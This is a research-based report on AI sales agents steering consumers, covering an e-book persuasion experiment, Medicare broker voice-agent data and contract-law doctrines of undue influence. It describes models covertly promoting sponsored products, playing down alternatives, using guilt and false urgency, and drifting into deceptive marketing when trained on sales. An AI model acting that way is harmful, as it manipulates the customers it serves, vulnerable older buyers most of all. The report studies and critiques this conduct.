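Each shopper in the chat groups got one of five leading models of the time, again at random: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the Chinese models DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b.

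| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book instead of $1 | Change after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Active persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
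| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

Replacing the search page with a chat assistant made little difference by itself, changing the share of shoppers who took a sponsored book by 4.4 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. When the assistant actively persuaded shoppers, the share was 34 points higher than with neutral chat, so about one shopper in three took a sponsored book because the assistant had pushed it.

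This suggests that when an agent sells insurance, the order in which it mentions the plans may matter less than how it describes them. Order could matter more on the phone, though, because callers can't look back at the options as these shoppers could.

The models' instructions told them to think about which strategies work and to make the sponsored book much more attractive, but gave them no script, so a deployer with no sales expertise could probably get similar results. In the groups without labels, the instructions also said that participants had consented to deception. A shop couldn't truthfully say this about its customers, and some models might refuse to mislead people without that assurance. But the instructions for the labelled group left it out, and the models still promoted the sponsored books in nearly the same way.

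Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models. With active persuasion, the rates ranged from 48% for GPT-5.2 to 68% for Claude Opus 4.5, but only about 80 people used each model, so the experiment could have missed a real difference. Stronger models have come out since, and these results don't show whether they would sell better.

### Playing down the alternatives

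The researchers sorted the models' persuasion tactics into eleven types and looked for them in 1,207 conversations. Three newer AI models coded the conversations, and a tactic counted only if all three found it. Their combined coding closely matched that of two human coders on a sample of 75 book descriptions.

When the models used active persuasion, they praised almost every sponsored book, and superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common in their descriptions of sponsored books than of others. They were also much more likely to connect a sponsored book with the shopper's own tastes (by 65 points) and to cite its popularity (by 33 points).

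The AI agents described books without a sponsor less favorably. Caveats and warnings were 55 percentage points more common for these books than for sponsored ones, and descriptions that gave no reason to be interested in the book were 42 points more common. Sponsored books also got 67 more words each, on average.

Caveats about the other books and flat descriptions of them predicted sponsored choices better than praise did. Salvi and colleagues estimated how the chance of a sponsored choice changed as a model went from treating all the books alike to using a tactic as one-sidedly as possible. The chance rose by 21 percentage points for caveats about the other books, 19 points for flat descriptions of them, and 12 points for personalisation. Praise had no significant association with the result.

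Part of the explanation is that nearly every sponsored book got lavish praise, so the researchers had hardly any conversations without it for comparison. Praise may well have helped in all of them. Shoppers may also be less wary of caveats. They expect a shop to praise its goods, but a remark that a book is "not for everyone" sounds candid, and they can easily miss that the sponsored book didn't get one. These figures are associations, because the models chose their own tactics. A shopper who already liked the sponsored book might have prompted the model to be less enthusiastic about the rest.

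If playing down the alternatives works, checking sales calls for false statements will miss much of the steering. An agent could describe one Medicare plan warmly and at length, then attach a true caveat to each of the others. In the experiment, the models' provably false praise was only 3 points more common for sponsored books, while claims that a shopper couldn't check against the catalogue, such as that critics consider a book essential reading, were 43 points more common.

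### What shoppers noticed

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes picked out the books they thought the system favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of those books that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

With active persuasion, only 22% of shoppers reported any bias. Those who did were usually right about where it was, since 80% of the books they flagged were sponsored, so the difficulty was in noticing the bias at all. About 11% of people in the two placement groups also reported bias, which suggests that some suspicion was unrelated to persuasion. With concealed persuasion, 15% reported bias, which is not significantly higher than in the placement groups.

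When the models concealed their persuasion, 41% of shoppers chose a sponsored book, 20 percentage points fewer than with open persuasion but 14 points more than with neutral chat. The share was lower than with open persuasion mainly because the models used their strongest tactics less. They wrote descriptions of more equal length and personalised their advice less. A deployer worried about complaints might accept fewer sponsored choices in exchange for customers who suspect almost nothing.

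Satisfaction scores did not reveal the steering either. Shoppers rated their overall experience 4.2 out of 5 on average with both the neutral assistant and the actively persuasive one, compared with 3.8 for the search page. They were also about equally confident in every group that their book suited them. Companies often cite satisfaction as evidence that an agent treats people well. eHealth (2025), for example, reports that 77% of callers rated its voice agent "exceptional", but that rating can't show whether the agent steered them.

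### Do labels help?

Labels and a warning did not clearly reduce persuasion. The share of sponsored choices was 5.7 percentage points lower with them than without. Salvi and colleagues had predicted a reduction, but this one could have been due to chance. The plausible range runs from a 15-point fall to a small rise, so labels may help somewhat. The researchers tested the labelled version about three weeks after the unlabelled one, with newly recruited participants, which makes a small difference harder to interpret. Even a 15-point fall would leave persuasion far more effective than neutral chat.

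One reason may be that the label told shoppers which book had a sponsor, but not that the assistant was describing the other four less enthusiastically. The models also occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Awareness did rise in the labelled group, where 40% reported bias, the highest figure of the five groups. The other 60% did not, which is odd because they had read a warning and seen the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people registered the labels without applying them to the assistant's advice. The wording of the question may also have lowered the figure, because someone who knows that a shop is promoting a book might not call this "bias". If so, the survey understates how many people knew about the promotion, but their choices show that knowing did not protect most of them.

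Labels could work less well for older customers, who tend to forget corrections sooner, or better for those with long experience of advertising. The experiment can't settle this. It also tested telling customers about sponsorship, not telling them that the seller is software. Everyone in the chat groups knew they were using an AI assistant.

People's stated interest in dealing with AI on the phone depends on the benefit the survey question mentions. eHealth reports that 50% of Medicare members in a survey would be interested in an AI phone agent "if it helped them get more efficient assistance". eHealth's *Investor Presentation* (2026) omits that condition and describes the same 50% as open to AI phone agents. The survey result doesn't show whether people buy more or less once they know they are talking to an AI.

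### Did shoppers want the books they chose?

Steering is less worrying if people end up with something they value. To test whether participants did, Salvi and colleagues let them keep their book or exchange it for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. The researchers conclude that the models created genuine interest, since people who had merely given in to pressure would have been more likely to take the cash.

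This is a weak test, though. Most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, and when the researchers offered $2 in a pilot, almost everyone took it. People who care so little about which book they get are easy to steer and have much less to regret than a customer whose new health plan excludes her cardiologist.

The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and let everyone choose again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the persuasion groups, which is a larger change than it looks because few people had kept the book in the first place. In the active persuasion group, 26 of the about 150 people who had kept it (roughly one in six) now took the cash, while five others switched from the cash to the book. In the search placement group, the share fell by about 1 point, which could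 be due to chance. Learning about the steering made some people value their choice less, but most who had kept the book still wanted it.

Salvi and colleagues point out that the task was simpler than real shopping, where people weigh a purchase against its cost. They tested only e-books, in a single session. Repeated conversations might build trust in an assistant or make people suspicious of it. The promotions were random, and a real advertiser might make them more effective by matching them to each shopper's tastes. The researchers also asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere. Real shoppers can do so, although someone on the phone with an insurance agent may not.

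### Calls to a Medicare broker

Evidence from real customers is scarcer and comes mainly from companies with something to sell. eHealth has published the most, and has compared its screening agent, Alice, with its human screeners three times:

| Date of figures | What eHealth measured | AI agent | Human screeners | Difference | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | After-hours callers interested in buying, during the pilot | 34.5% | 18.5% | 16.0 points | 86% |
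| November 2025 | After-hours callers interested in buying | 30.9% | 24.4% | 6.5 points | 27% |
| February 2026 | People who enrolled in a plan in the autumn season | 24.8% | 22.3% | 2.5 points | 11% |

Regal's *eHealth Elevates the Medicare Experience*, a case study by Alice's supplier, advertises a 27% increase in "purchase interest". This is the relative difference between the November figures of 24.4% and 30.9%. Six or seven more callers in every hundred wanted to buy, but a reader could easily think it was 27 more.

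destinationCRM then overstated the claim, reporting that the agent was outselling its human counterparts with a "27 percent higher purchase rate", although the figure measured interest. eHealth's *Open Enrollment Recap* (2026) put the relative difference in actual enrolments at 11%. eHealth later told investors that the gain was 2.4 points, close to the 2.5 in the earlier release. In its *EHTH Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, eHealth said more cautiously that its AI screener performed "on par or better than human screeners".

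Researchers who study transcripts face a similar problem. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) cautions that an AI system's recommendation of a product is not evidence that anyone bought it. A regulator with a full set of transcripts would still need sales records to learn which conversations led to purchases.

Even the enrolment figures don't show that Alice is more persuasive than a person. eHealth doesn't say it assigned callers at random, and its description of the service suggests it didn't. By November 2025, Alice was taking all after-hours calls about Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's own Medicare coverage, and helping during business hours when staff were unavailable. The human screeners in the comparison therefore probably spoke to different people at different times. Regal's software allows controlled tests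 of one version against another, but neither company says these figures came from such a test.

The human screeners' results are another reason for caution. The share of their callers who were interested in buying rose from 18.5% in the April figures to 24.4% in the November figures. This 5.9-point rise is almost as large as the AI agent's advantage in November, so the season or the mix of callers evidently has a large effect.

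Speed could explain much of the remaining difference. Alice answers every call immediately, whereas eHealth's customers could previously spend hours in a queue, according to destinationCRM. People who have waited that long may be too annoyed to buy, although those who stay on the line may also be the keenest. Regal reports that calls with Alice are also substantially shorter, and that moving the disclaimers later meant more callers reached a licensed agent. These changes could raise enrolment without Alice persuading anyone.

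A claim about another Medicare sales agent, Sophia, fits this explanation. According to HIT Consultant, Sophia matched human conversion rates during working hours in its maker's tests and achieved four times as many conversions after hours. If the software were more persuasive than people, it should have beaten them during the day as well, so its advantage may be that it answers the phone at night.

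Published results are also probably too favourable. A MedCity News article cites a report that up to 80% of AI contact centre projects could fail, and companies have little reason to publicise failures. The same article advises companies not to compare a new voice agent with their best human advisers until the software is stable. This is sensible for testing, but early comparisons may therefore be with weaker staff. eHealth's figures compare Alice with screeners, so they don't show how well it would do the licensed agents' job.

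Even a small difference in enrolment matters when an agent handles many calls. ElevenLabs says its agent for MyPlanAdvocate handled about 210,000 calls a month in the enrolment season. If an agent there raised enrolment by the same 2.5 points, it would add more than 5,000 enrolments a month. Commissions also give sellers a strong incentive. eHealth expected lifetime commission of about $1,300 from each Medicare Advantage member who joined in late 2025. At that rate, an extra 25 enrolments per thousand callers would be worth about $33,000, provided the insurers approved them all.

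It is unknown whether the extra customers were better off. eHealth reports that people who compared plans could have saved an average of $1,676 a year, but it calculated this from the cheapest similar plan in each person's area, not from the plan each person chose. It also didn't report savings separately for callers Alice had screened.

### Does selling harder lead to deception?

The models in the e-book experiment followed fixed instructions. A company can also train a model on its own sales results, so it learns to repeat whatever sells best. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated sales competition with models trained this way and found that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, even though the models had explicit instructions to remain truthful. In a similar simulation of social media, a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation.

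Simulations can't show how often real customers would believe the false claims, and a percentage rise doesn't show how common deception already was. But the mechanism is plausible, because a false claim that wins sales counts as a success in any system that measures only sales. Regal describes weekly reviews of live calls at eHealth, after which every update reaches the whole system automatically. People who read each change before it goes live have a chance to catch a false claim, but they lose that chance if a model trains itself on sales figures.

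*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested what happens when a model is instructed to manipulate people. Its nine experiments used Google's Gemini 3 Pro and involved 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Some participants read cards that favoured one option, while others talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of promoting that option. One version of the model was told to use manipulative tactics, such as guilt, fear and false urgency, and the other was told not to deceive people or make things up.

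Two of the tasks resembled selling. In the first, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 (or a local equivalent) between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake a small real bonus on their strategy. People who talked to either version of the model were more likely to switch to favoring the other fund, and to stake their bonus, than people who read the cards. The manipulative version was better than the restrained one only at strengthening preferences people already had.

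In the second task, which involved two invented food supplements, the manipulative version changed more minds than the cards or the restrained version did. But Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference in how many people gave up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement, the closest thing in the study to a purchase. An AI agent can apparently change what people say they prefer without changing what they pay for.

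Manipulation was not always necessary for persuasion. In a third task, on public policy, the model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to use such tactics, and in 8.8% when it wasn't. Both versions persuaded people better than the cards did, and the difference between the two versions was not significant. If the same is true of selling, a deployer that forbids manipulation may lose few sales, but its customers could still face strong persuasion because much of the model's influence doesn't depend on those tactics.

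These experiments compare AI with cards or a search page, so they can't show whether it sells better than a good salesperson. Akbulut and colleagues cite research in which AI models were more persuasive than political consultants and people with a financial incentive to persuade. They also cite large experiments in which AI persuaded people mainly by giving them many facts, and personalisation had little effect. The e-book assistants seem to have persuaded people differently. They described sponsored books in less analytical language than other books, and personalisation was one of the few tactics that predicted success, so findings about political arguments may be a poor guide to selling.

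### What is missing for older buyers

Salvi and colleagues recorded participants' ages but did not report results by age. Only 129 of the 2,012 participants (6.4%) were 65 or over, or about 26 in each group. An estimate based on 26 people has a margin of error of nearly 20 percentage points, so a separate analysis would have detected only a very large difference between older and younger shoppers.

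Those 129 people were also unusual for their age in that they read e-books every week and took paid surveys online. Three-quarters of the whole sample used an AI assistant at least a few times a week, whereas most Americans over 65 don't use chatbots at all. Most callers to a Medicare broker probably have less practice with this kind of software.

In the Google DeepMind study, results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, which is a reason not to assume that everyone responds alike. If the same model affects people differently in different countries, it may also affect people of 30 and 80 differently, though the country results don't show this.

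eHealth's callers are mostly old enough for Medicare, which makes its figures the most relevant to this question in one respect. But the company doesn't report results for different ages within that group, or for people with poor memory. An overall gain of 2.5 points could mean that Alice helped everyone a little by answering promptly. It could also mean that Alice had a large effect on a few confused callers and none on the rest.

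A better experiment would recruit equal numbers of older and younger adults, test their memory, and randomly assign them to talk by phone with a neutral or a persuasive agent. It should also use products that researchers can rank for each buyer. Boyle and colleagues' questions about health plans had correct answers, and similar questions would let researchers count how many people in each age group a persuasive agent moved from a better plan to a worse one.

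## When does a seller's pressure make a contract voidable?

If a sales agent persuades a customer to choose a worse product, she is usually bound by the contract. Unless the seller deceived her, contract law lets her undo it only if the seller's pressure overrode her own judgement, or if the seller took unfair advantage of a weakness it knew about. Such a contract is voidable, which means that it stands until she chooses to undo it. If she succeeds, each side returns what it received.

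Judges developed these rules in disputes between people. The rules apply fairly easily to an AI agent that hurries a customer, but they are harder to apply to an agent that she has come to trust, or to one that recorded signs of confusion that no human at the company noticed.

### Actual and presumed influence

Undue influence comes from equity, the branch of English law in which judges corrected unfair results of the older common law. The common law's own rule against pressure, duress, at first covered little more than physical coercion. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, decided eight appeals about wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' debts. Lord Nicholls, who wrote the leading opinion, described two forms of undue influence:

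- Actual undue influence is open pressure, such as an unlawful threat.
- Presumed undue influence arises from a relationship. One person relies on another, often to look after her money, and he puts his own interests ahead of hers. He may not have to press her at all, because she already tends to do what he suggests.

A person who wants to undo a transaction normally has to prove that undue influence brought it about. This is difficult if there was no threat and no witness. Lord Nicholls explained that she can instead prove that she trusted the other party with her financial affairs and that the transaction "calls for explanation". A court will then normally infer undue influence unless the other party produces evidence against it. The overall burden of proof stays with her, but a seller who cannot explain the transaction is likely to lose.

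The requirement that a transaction be suspicious goes back to *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), in which a woman had given away almost all her property after joining a religious sisterhood. Lord Justice Lindley said that a small gift to a trusted person raises no presumption of undue influence, but that the recipient must justify a gift too large to be explained by friendship, charity or other ordinary motives. Lord Nicholls pointed out that without this limit, courts would have to suspect every Christmas present from a child to a parent. The recipient needs a stronger explanation when the transaction is worse for the weaker party.

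In a few relationships, such as solicitor and client or doctor and patient, courts assume that one person had influence over the other, so the person challenging the contract does not have to prove trust. Bank and customer is not one of them, and a bank's customer can show the necessary trust only in exceptional cases. An insurer's customer is probably in much the same position.

American law is similar. Section 177 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, defines undue influence as unfair persuasion of someone who is under the persuader's domination, or whose relationship with the persuader justifies them in assuming the persuader will not act against their welfare.

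### Pressure without a relationship

The best-known American case on high-pressure persuasion concerned a teacher's resignation rather than a sale. In June 1964, police in California arrested Donald Odorizzi, an elementary school teacher, on charges of homosexual activity that were dismissed the following month. He had gone 40 hours without sleep when his school's principal and the district's superintendent came to his apartment. By his account, they told him that they had his interests at heart, that he had no time to consult a lawyer, and that the district would dismiss him and publicise his arrest unless he resigned at once. He signed, and later sued to get his job back.

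In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), the California Court of Appeal allowed Odorizzi's claim of undue influence to proceed, without deciding whether his account was true. It rejected his other grounds for reasons that show the limits of related doctrines. Duress requires an unlawful threat, but the district had a legal right to start dismissal proceedings. Fraud requires a knowing falsehood, and Odorizzi had not properly alleged one. The court also found no relationship of trust, because an employer and employee discussing the employee's departure are each expected to protect their own interests.

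Lack of capacity is a matter of degree. Under the California rules the court described, a person may have no understanding, or some understanding but too little to make a contract. A milder weakness doesn't prevent someone from making a contract, but it can count towards undue influence. This weakness may be temporary, and may be no more than "a lack of full vigor due to age" or emotional anguish. Most people with mild cognitive impairment probably fall in this last group, since they still manage their own affairs.

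The court defined undue influence as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". It usually combines a susceptible person with excessive pressure, and ordinary pressure on a very weak person can be as unfair as extraordinary pressure on a strong one. The court listed seven signs of what it called overpersuasion:

1. The persuader raises the transaction at an unusual or inappropriate time.
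2. The parties complete it in an unusual place.
3. The persuader insists on finishing at once.
4. The persuader puts extreme emphasis on the bad consequences of delay.
5. Several people work on one.
6. The weaker party has no adviser of their own.
7. The persuader says there is no time to consult a lawyer or financial adviser.

No single sign is decisive, but several together may make the persuasion excessive. Two of the court's examples involved transactions that courts had undone. In one, a land broker and four companions woke a woman at one in the morning and told her that an airport deal would collapse unless she signed a commission agreement immediately. In the other, four of a dead man's relatives persuaded his pregnant widow to sign away her share of his estate within a day or two of his funeral.

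The same opinion allows much hard selling. A woman who buys an unflattering dress because the saleswoman "used all her wiles" has to keep it, and so does a man who buys desert land after hearing that it will be the next Palm Springs. The court said the school district could safely have called Odorizzi to the office during business hours a day or two later, explained his options, told him he was free to seek advice, and let him sleep on it. An AI sales agent could do nearly all of this at little cost.

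The seven signs mostly concern haste and isolation, so they would miss much of the steering in Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment. An assistant can play down the alternatives at an ordinary hour and with the shopper's lawyer present. Undue influence also fits such steering poorly in principle, because a shopper who has heard a one-sided comparison may be fully convinced. In a thesis on English and Italian law, Faraoni argues that existing contract doctrines fail to deal with computer manipulation that works without deception.

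Legal scholars disagree about how to reform the doctrine of undue influence. Keren (2023), in *The Unbearable Narrowness of Undue Influence*, wants courts to extend it to all manipulation that leads to contracts, including digital techniques that exploit weaknesses everyone has. Boyle (2024), in *Undoing Undue Influence*, proposes that courts stop considering the victim's vulnerability, arguing that this has made their decisions too subjective. Boyle's proposal would spare older people an inquiry into whether they are weak-minded, but someone who gave in to mild pressure because she was confused would lose protection unless another doctrine covered her. Keren's would protect more buyers, but courts would need a way to distinguish manipulation from ordinary sales persuasion.

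### Taking advantage of a known weakness

A court can set aside a contract for unconscionability even if nobody pressured the buyer. In the leading Australian case, *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* (1983), an elderly migrant couple guaranteed the debts of their son's company with a mortgage. The bank manager visited their home to collect the signatures and explained nothing about the document, according to Australian Contract Law's *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio*. The High Court of Australia set the guarantee aside.

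The decision rests on the principle that a court may undo a transaction if one party was at a special disadvantage and the stronger party knew enough about it and unfairly took advantage (Bigwood, Ridge and Paterson, 2025, *The Amadio Principle Four Decades On*). The disadvantage must seriously affect the weaker party's ability to protect their own interests. Two of the five judges in the case did not think the parents were at such a disadvantage, so the outcome of similar disputes can be hard to predict.

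Undue influence mainly concerns whether the buyer's decision was really her own, while unconscionable dealing concerns how the seller treated someone it knew to be weak. In the United States, courts usually consider whether both the bargaining process and the contract's terms were unfair. In *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting*, Cheong and Zou describe this as a sliding scale, on which very unfair terms can make up for weaker evidence of unfair bargaining.

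### California's four factors

California has a newer statutory definition of undue influence, written with older victims in mind. Section 15610.70 of the Welfare and Institutions Code, which FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code* (2025) reproduces, defines it as "excessive persuasion" that overcomes a person's free will and results in inequity. A court has to consider all of these factors:

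- The victim's vulnerability, which may come from age, illness, impaired thinking, emotional distress, isolation or dependency. Whether the influencer "knew or should have known" of it also counts.
- The influencer's apparent authority, for instance as a family member, professional adviser or expert.
- The influencer's tactics, such as affection, intimidation, haste, secrecy, control over information, or changes at inappropriate times and places.
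- The fairness of the result, including the cost to the victim, the value she received and any departure from what she had previously intended.

An unfair result is not enough by itself. *Undue Influence* (Quinn and Heisler, 2019) reports that the factors came from a 2010 study, which found that they were common to legal and social-work writing on undue influence.

The definition applies to claims of elder financial abuse, which can lead to damages, and to disputes over wills and trusts. Quinn and Heisler note that California's previous definition, from 1872, still governs contract disputes. The California Legislature said in *Cal. Prob. Code § 86* (2013) that it meant the new definition to supplement the common law meaning of undue influence. A lawyer who wants only to undo a sale would therefore start with Odorizzi's case and might use the four factors to organise the evidence.

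### A widow buys an annuity

In this invented example, Ruth Lowe is 79 and lost her husband six weeks ago. She can't sleep, so three times in one week she calls an insurer at about eleven at night and talks to its voice agent. On the first call she mentions her husband's death. On the third she buys an annuity, a contract under which she pays a lump sum and the insurer pays her an income. It costs $150,000 of her $200,000 in savings, pays noticeably less than rival products, and carries a heavy charge if she withdraws the money within ten years. The agent described the annuity warmly but accurately, told her about the charge and never hurried her.

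On these facts, the sale probably stands. She was vulnerable, the agent had been told why, and the result is poor. But she chose the time herself, and the only other sign of overpersuasion is that she had no adviser. A high price is not a ground for undoing the contract. The table changes one fact at a time.

| Changed fact | Likely answer | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rings her at eleven, instead of the other way round | Uncertain | The insurer now chose the hour and approached a grieving woman, but still did not hurry her |
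| The agent says the rate ends at midnight and that she has no time to ring her daughter | Probably voidable | Haste, warnings about delay and discouragement of advice, all late at night |
| For a year she has taken every money decision to the agent, which the insurer calls her "personal adviser" | Probably voidable unless the insurer can explain the sale | Trust, together with a purchase that takes most of her savings |
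| She asks the same question five times and takes the agent for her late husband's broker | Probably voidable if the insurer counts as having known | Unconscionable dealing, or lack of capacity if she did not understand the purchase |
| The agent tells her she can withdraw her money free of charge | Voidable if she relied on it | Misrepresentation, which requires no pressure |

If the midnight deadline is genuine, a claim of fraud would fail, but a claim of undue influence might not, because a persuader can override someone's will without saying anything false. But an agent that mentions a genuine deadline once and suggests she ring her daughter in the morning is giving her useful information. The insurer would be in a still stronger position if it held the rate for her until she had taken advice.

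Suppose the agent uses the midnight deadline, but the buyer's husband died ten years ago and she has always stayed up late. Her claim is weaker because she must rely mostly on her age to show that she was susceptible to pressure. If she is also a retired accountant who has bought annuities before, she may well lose. A court could still set aside a capable person's contract if the pressure was extraordinary, but the California Court of Appeal acknowledged that few decisions had done so when the persuader misrepresented nothing.

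Now suppose she faced the same pressure but the annuity was excellent value. California's statutory definition of undue influence would no longer apply, because it requires an unfair result. Although people rarely sue over a good transaction, she could still have a claim under English law, where Lord Nicholls confirmed that a victim of undue influence need not show that the transaction was bad for her.

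Independent advice before the purchase would help the insurer but would not be decisive. As Lord Nicholls observed, a person can fully understand a transaction and still enter it under someone else's influence. If Ruth's adviser told her not to buy and she bought anyway to avoid disappointing the agent, the advice might even support her case.

### Can a customer have a relationship of trust with software?

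In the third row of the table, Ruth's claim depends on whether she can place legally relevant trust in a machine. Paterson and Bant (2026), in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, point out that courts have generally applied undue influence to relationships between humans, whereas AI is not sentient and pursues purposes set by humans. People still become attached to it. Clare Huntington, a family-law professor, says in Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* that users of AI companions "really do experience the relationships as real".

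The software's lack of feelings may not matter much. Lord Nicholls's test was whether one party had placed enough trust and confidence in the other, whatever their relationship. Ruth's contract is with the insurer. If the insurer builds an agent that invites her to rely on it, and she does, a court could treat her as trusting the insurer through its software, much as a client trusts a firm through the employee who answers her calls.

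Marks (2026), in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, makes a similar argument about fiduciary duties, the strict obligations of loyalty and care that advisers such as lawyers owe their clients. Marks argues that courts should look at how the deployer markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how users actually rely on it. Where these create real trust, the deployer owes the duties, and standard terms of service should not remove them. Marks thinks courts can do this without new legislation, but no court is bound to accept the proposal.

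This approach would probably distinguish between the agents that older customers meet today. A Medicare screening agent gives callers little reason to trust it with their finances, while an agent that remembers a customer's worries, calls itself her adviser and tells her which policy to buy gives her much more. Marks also accepts that people may reasonably expect less from a "doctor bot" than from a doctor. An insurer could similarly argue that nobody should expect impartial advice from software that openly sells the insurer's own products. That argument is fair for a first call, but it is much weaker after the agent has spent a year inviting the customer to confide in it, and it fails if the marketing promised impartiality.

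### Whose knowledge counts?

Ruth's repeated questions are in the transcript, but no employee heard them. Her claim of unconscionable dealing could depend on whether the insurer "knew" she was confused.

The manager in the Amadio case met the couple in person. By contrast, in *Garcia v National Australia Bank Ltd* (1998), the High Court of Australia described how a trial judge had rejected the same kind of claim from a woman who had guaranteed her husband's business debts. The bank had seen "an intelligent articulate lady with a professional position" who appeared to sign willingly, and it had no reason to be suspicious. The woman won at trial under a different rule, which protects wives who guarantee their husbands' debts.

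Australian judges have since disagreed about how much the stronger party must know. Bigwood and colleagues explain that in *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne* (2013) the High Court required actual knowledge or wilful blindness, and held that indifference to the other party's circumstances is not enough. But in *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017) it used the looser phrase "knew or ought to have known". Bigwood and colleagues want courts to cover careless sellers as well as deliberate exploiters, provided the seller knew enough about the weakness and then failed to take reasonable steps.

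If a contract were voidable only when a person at the company knew of the customer's condition, deployers would have an incentive not to monitor their agents' calls. A company could let its agent handle thousands of calls, read none of the transcripts and truthfully say that nobody knew about any customer's condition. Wilful blindness might cover a deployer that had reason to suspect a problem and chose not to look, but not one that never considered it.

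Courts could instead look to the people who designed the system. The Singapore Court of Appeal did so in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over cryptocurrency trades that software had carried out at about 250 times the market price. The court considered what the programmer had known and intended, and it did not undo the trades under the doctrine of mistake. Cheong and Zou think the law of unconscionability has to change to deal with contracts like these. The programmer's state of mind is even less useful for judging a language model's conduct, because nobody wrote the sentences it says to Ruth or foresaw her replies.

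It may be more sensible to ask what a competent human seller would have noticed in the same conversation. If a human employee had heard Ruth mistake him for her late husband's broker, the law would normally treat his employer as knowing it too. Replacing him with software should not reduce what the company is treated as knowing. Marks reports that Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin have proposed a similar approach for AI in general, in which courts would hold software to objective standards of conduct because it has no intentions. California's phrase "knew or should have known" already allows for such a standard.

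Even an objective standard leaves some customers exposed. A customer with the kind of early, undiagnosed decline that Boyle and colleagues studied may sound entirely well on a first call, so that no reasonable seller would notice it. The law of unconscionable dealing then gives her little protection, however bad the product is.

For loans, English law avoids some of this difficulty by looking at the type of transaction rather than the individual's state of mind. In *Waller-Edwards (Appellant) v One Savings Bank Plc (Respondent)* (2025), the UK Supreme Court considered a couple's joint remortgage for £384,000, of which £39,500 was to pay off the man's own debts. He had obtained his partner's agreement through undue influence, but the bank did not know this. The court held that a lender must take protective steps whenever it can see that more than a trivial part of a non-commercial joint loan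 will pay one borrower's debts. It rejected a test that depended on all the circumstances, because a clear rule is easier to apply.

The ruling concerns pressure from a partner, so it would not help Ruth against an insurer that pressured her directly. But it shows that courts can impose duties based on facts evident from the transaction itself. Software can check whether a purchase would take three-quarters of a person's savings far more reliably than it can judge whether that person is confused.

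### Is the deployer responsible for what the agent says?

Deployers are unlikely to escape responsibility by blaming the software. The clearest decision so far is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket. The chatbot linked to a page on the airline's website that said the policy did not apply after travel. The airline refused to give Moffatt a refund.

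Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called the argument "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt won $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. It also concerned careless misinformation, not pressure, and the tribunal awarded damages rather than undoing a contract. Still, it would be strange to hold a company responsible for its agent's wrong answer about fares but not for its agent's threats. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, in the Syracuse Journal of Science & Technology Law, reaches the same result through apparent authority, the rule that binds a business when it leads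 customers to reasonably believe that someone can speak for it. The article argues that this requires no change in the law, and that any other rule would let companies pass the cost of cheap automation on to customers.

In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act also treats an electronic agent as the tool of the person who uses it. Every state except New York has adopted this model law, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under Section 14, which the Massachusetts Legislature enacted as *Automated transactions; contracts*, a person can make a contract by dealing with an electronic agent, but she must be free to refuse and must know or have reason to know that her actions will lead the agent to complete the deal. Neither Ruth nor the insurer can therefore escape the contract simply because no human at the insurer took part.

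Section 14 of the Act settles whether a contract can be formed through an algorithm, but it leaves the rest of contract law in place, including the rules on undue influence and unconscionability. Scholz (2018) criticises the Act because courts could read it as approving every such contract merely because it is electronic, but that reading would go too far.

Section 10 gives individuals a narrow right to undo their own errors. Suppose Ruth means to invest $15,000 but types an extra zero on her telephone keypad. If the agent gave her no chance to catch or correct the error, she can avoid its effect, provided she reports it promptly, returns anything she received as the insurer reasonably directs, and has not used or benefited from it. The insurer can't remove this right in its terms, but it can give her a chance to correct the error by having the agent read the amount back and wait for her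 to confirm it. If the agent mishears a figure that she gave correctly, the ordinary law of mistake usually applies instead. Neither rule helps a customer who entered the amount she intended, even if the agent persuaded her to choose it.

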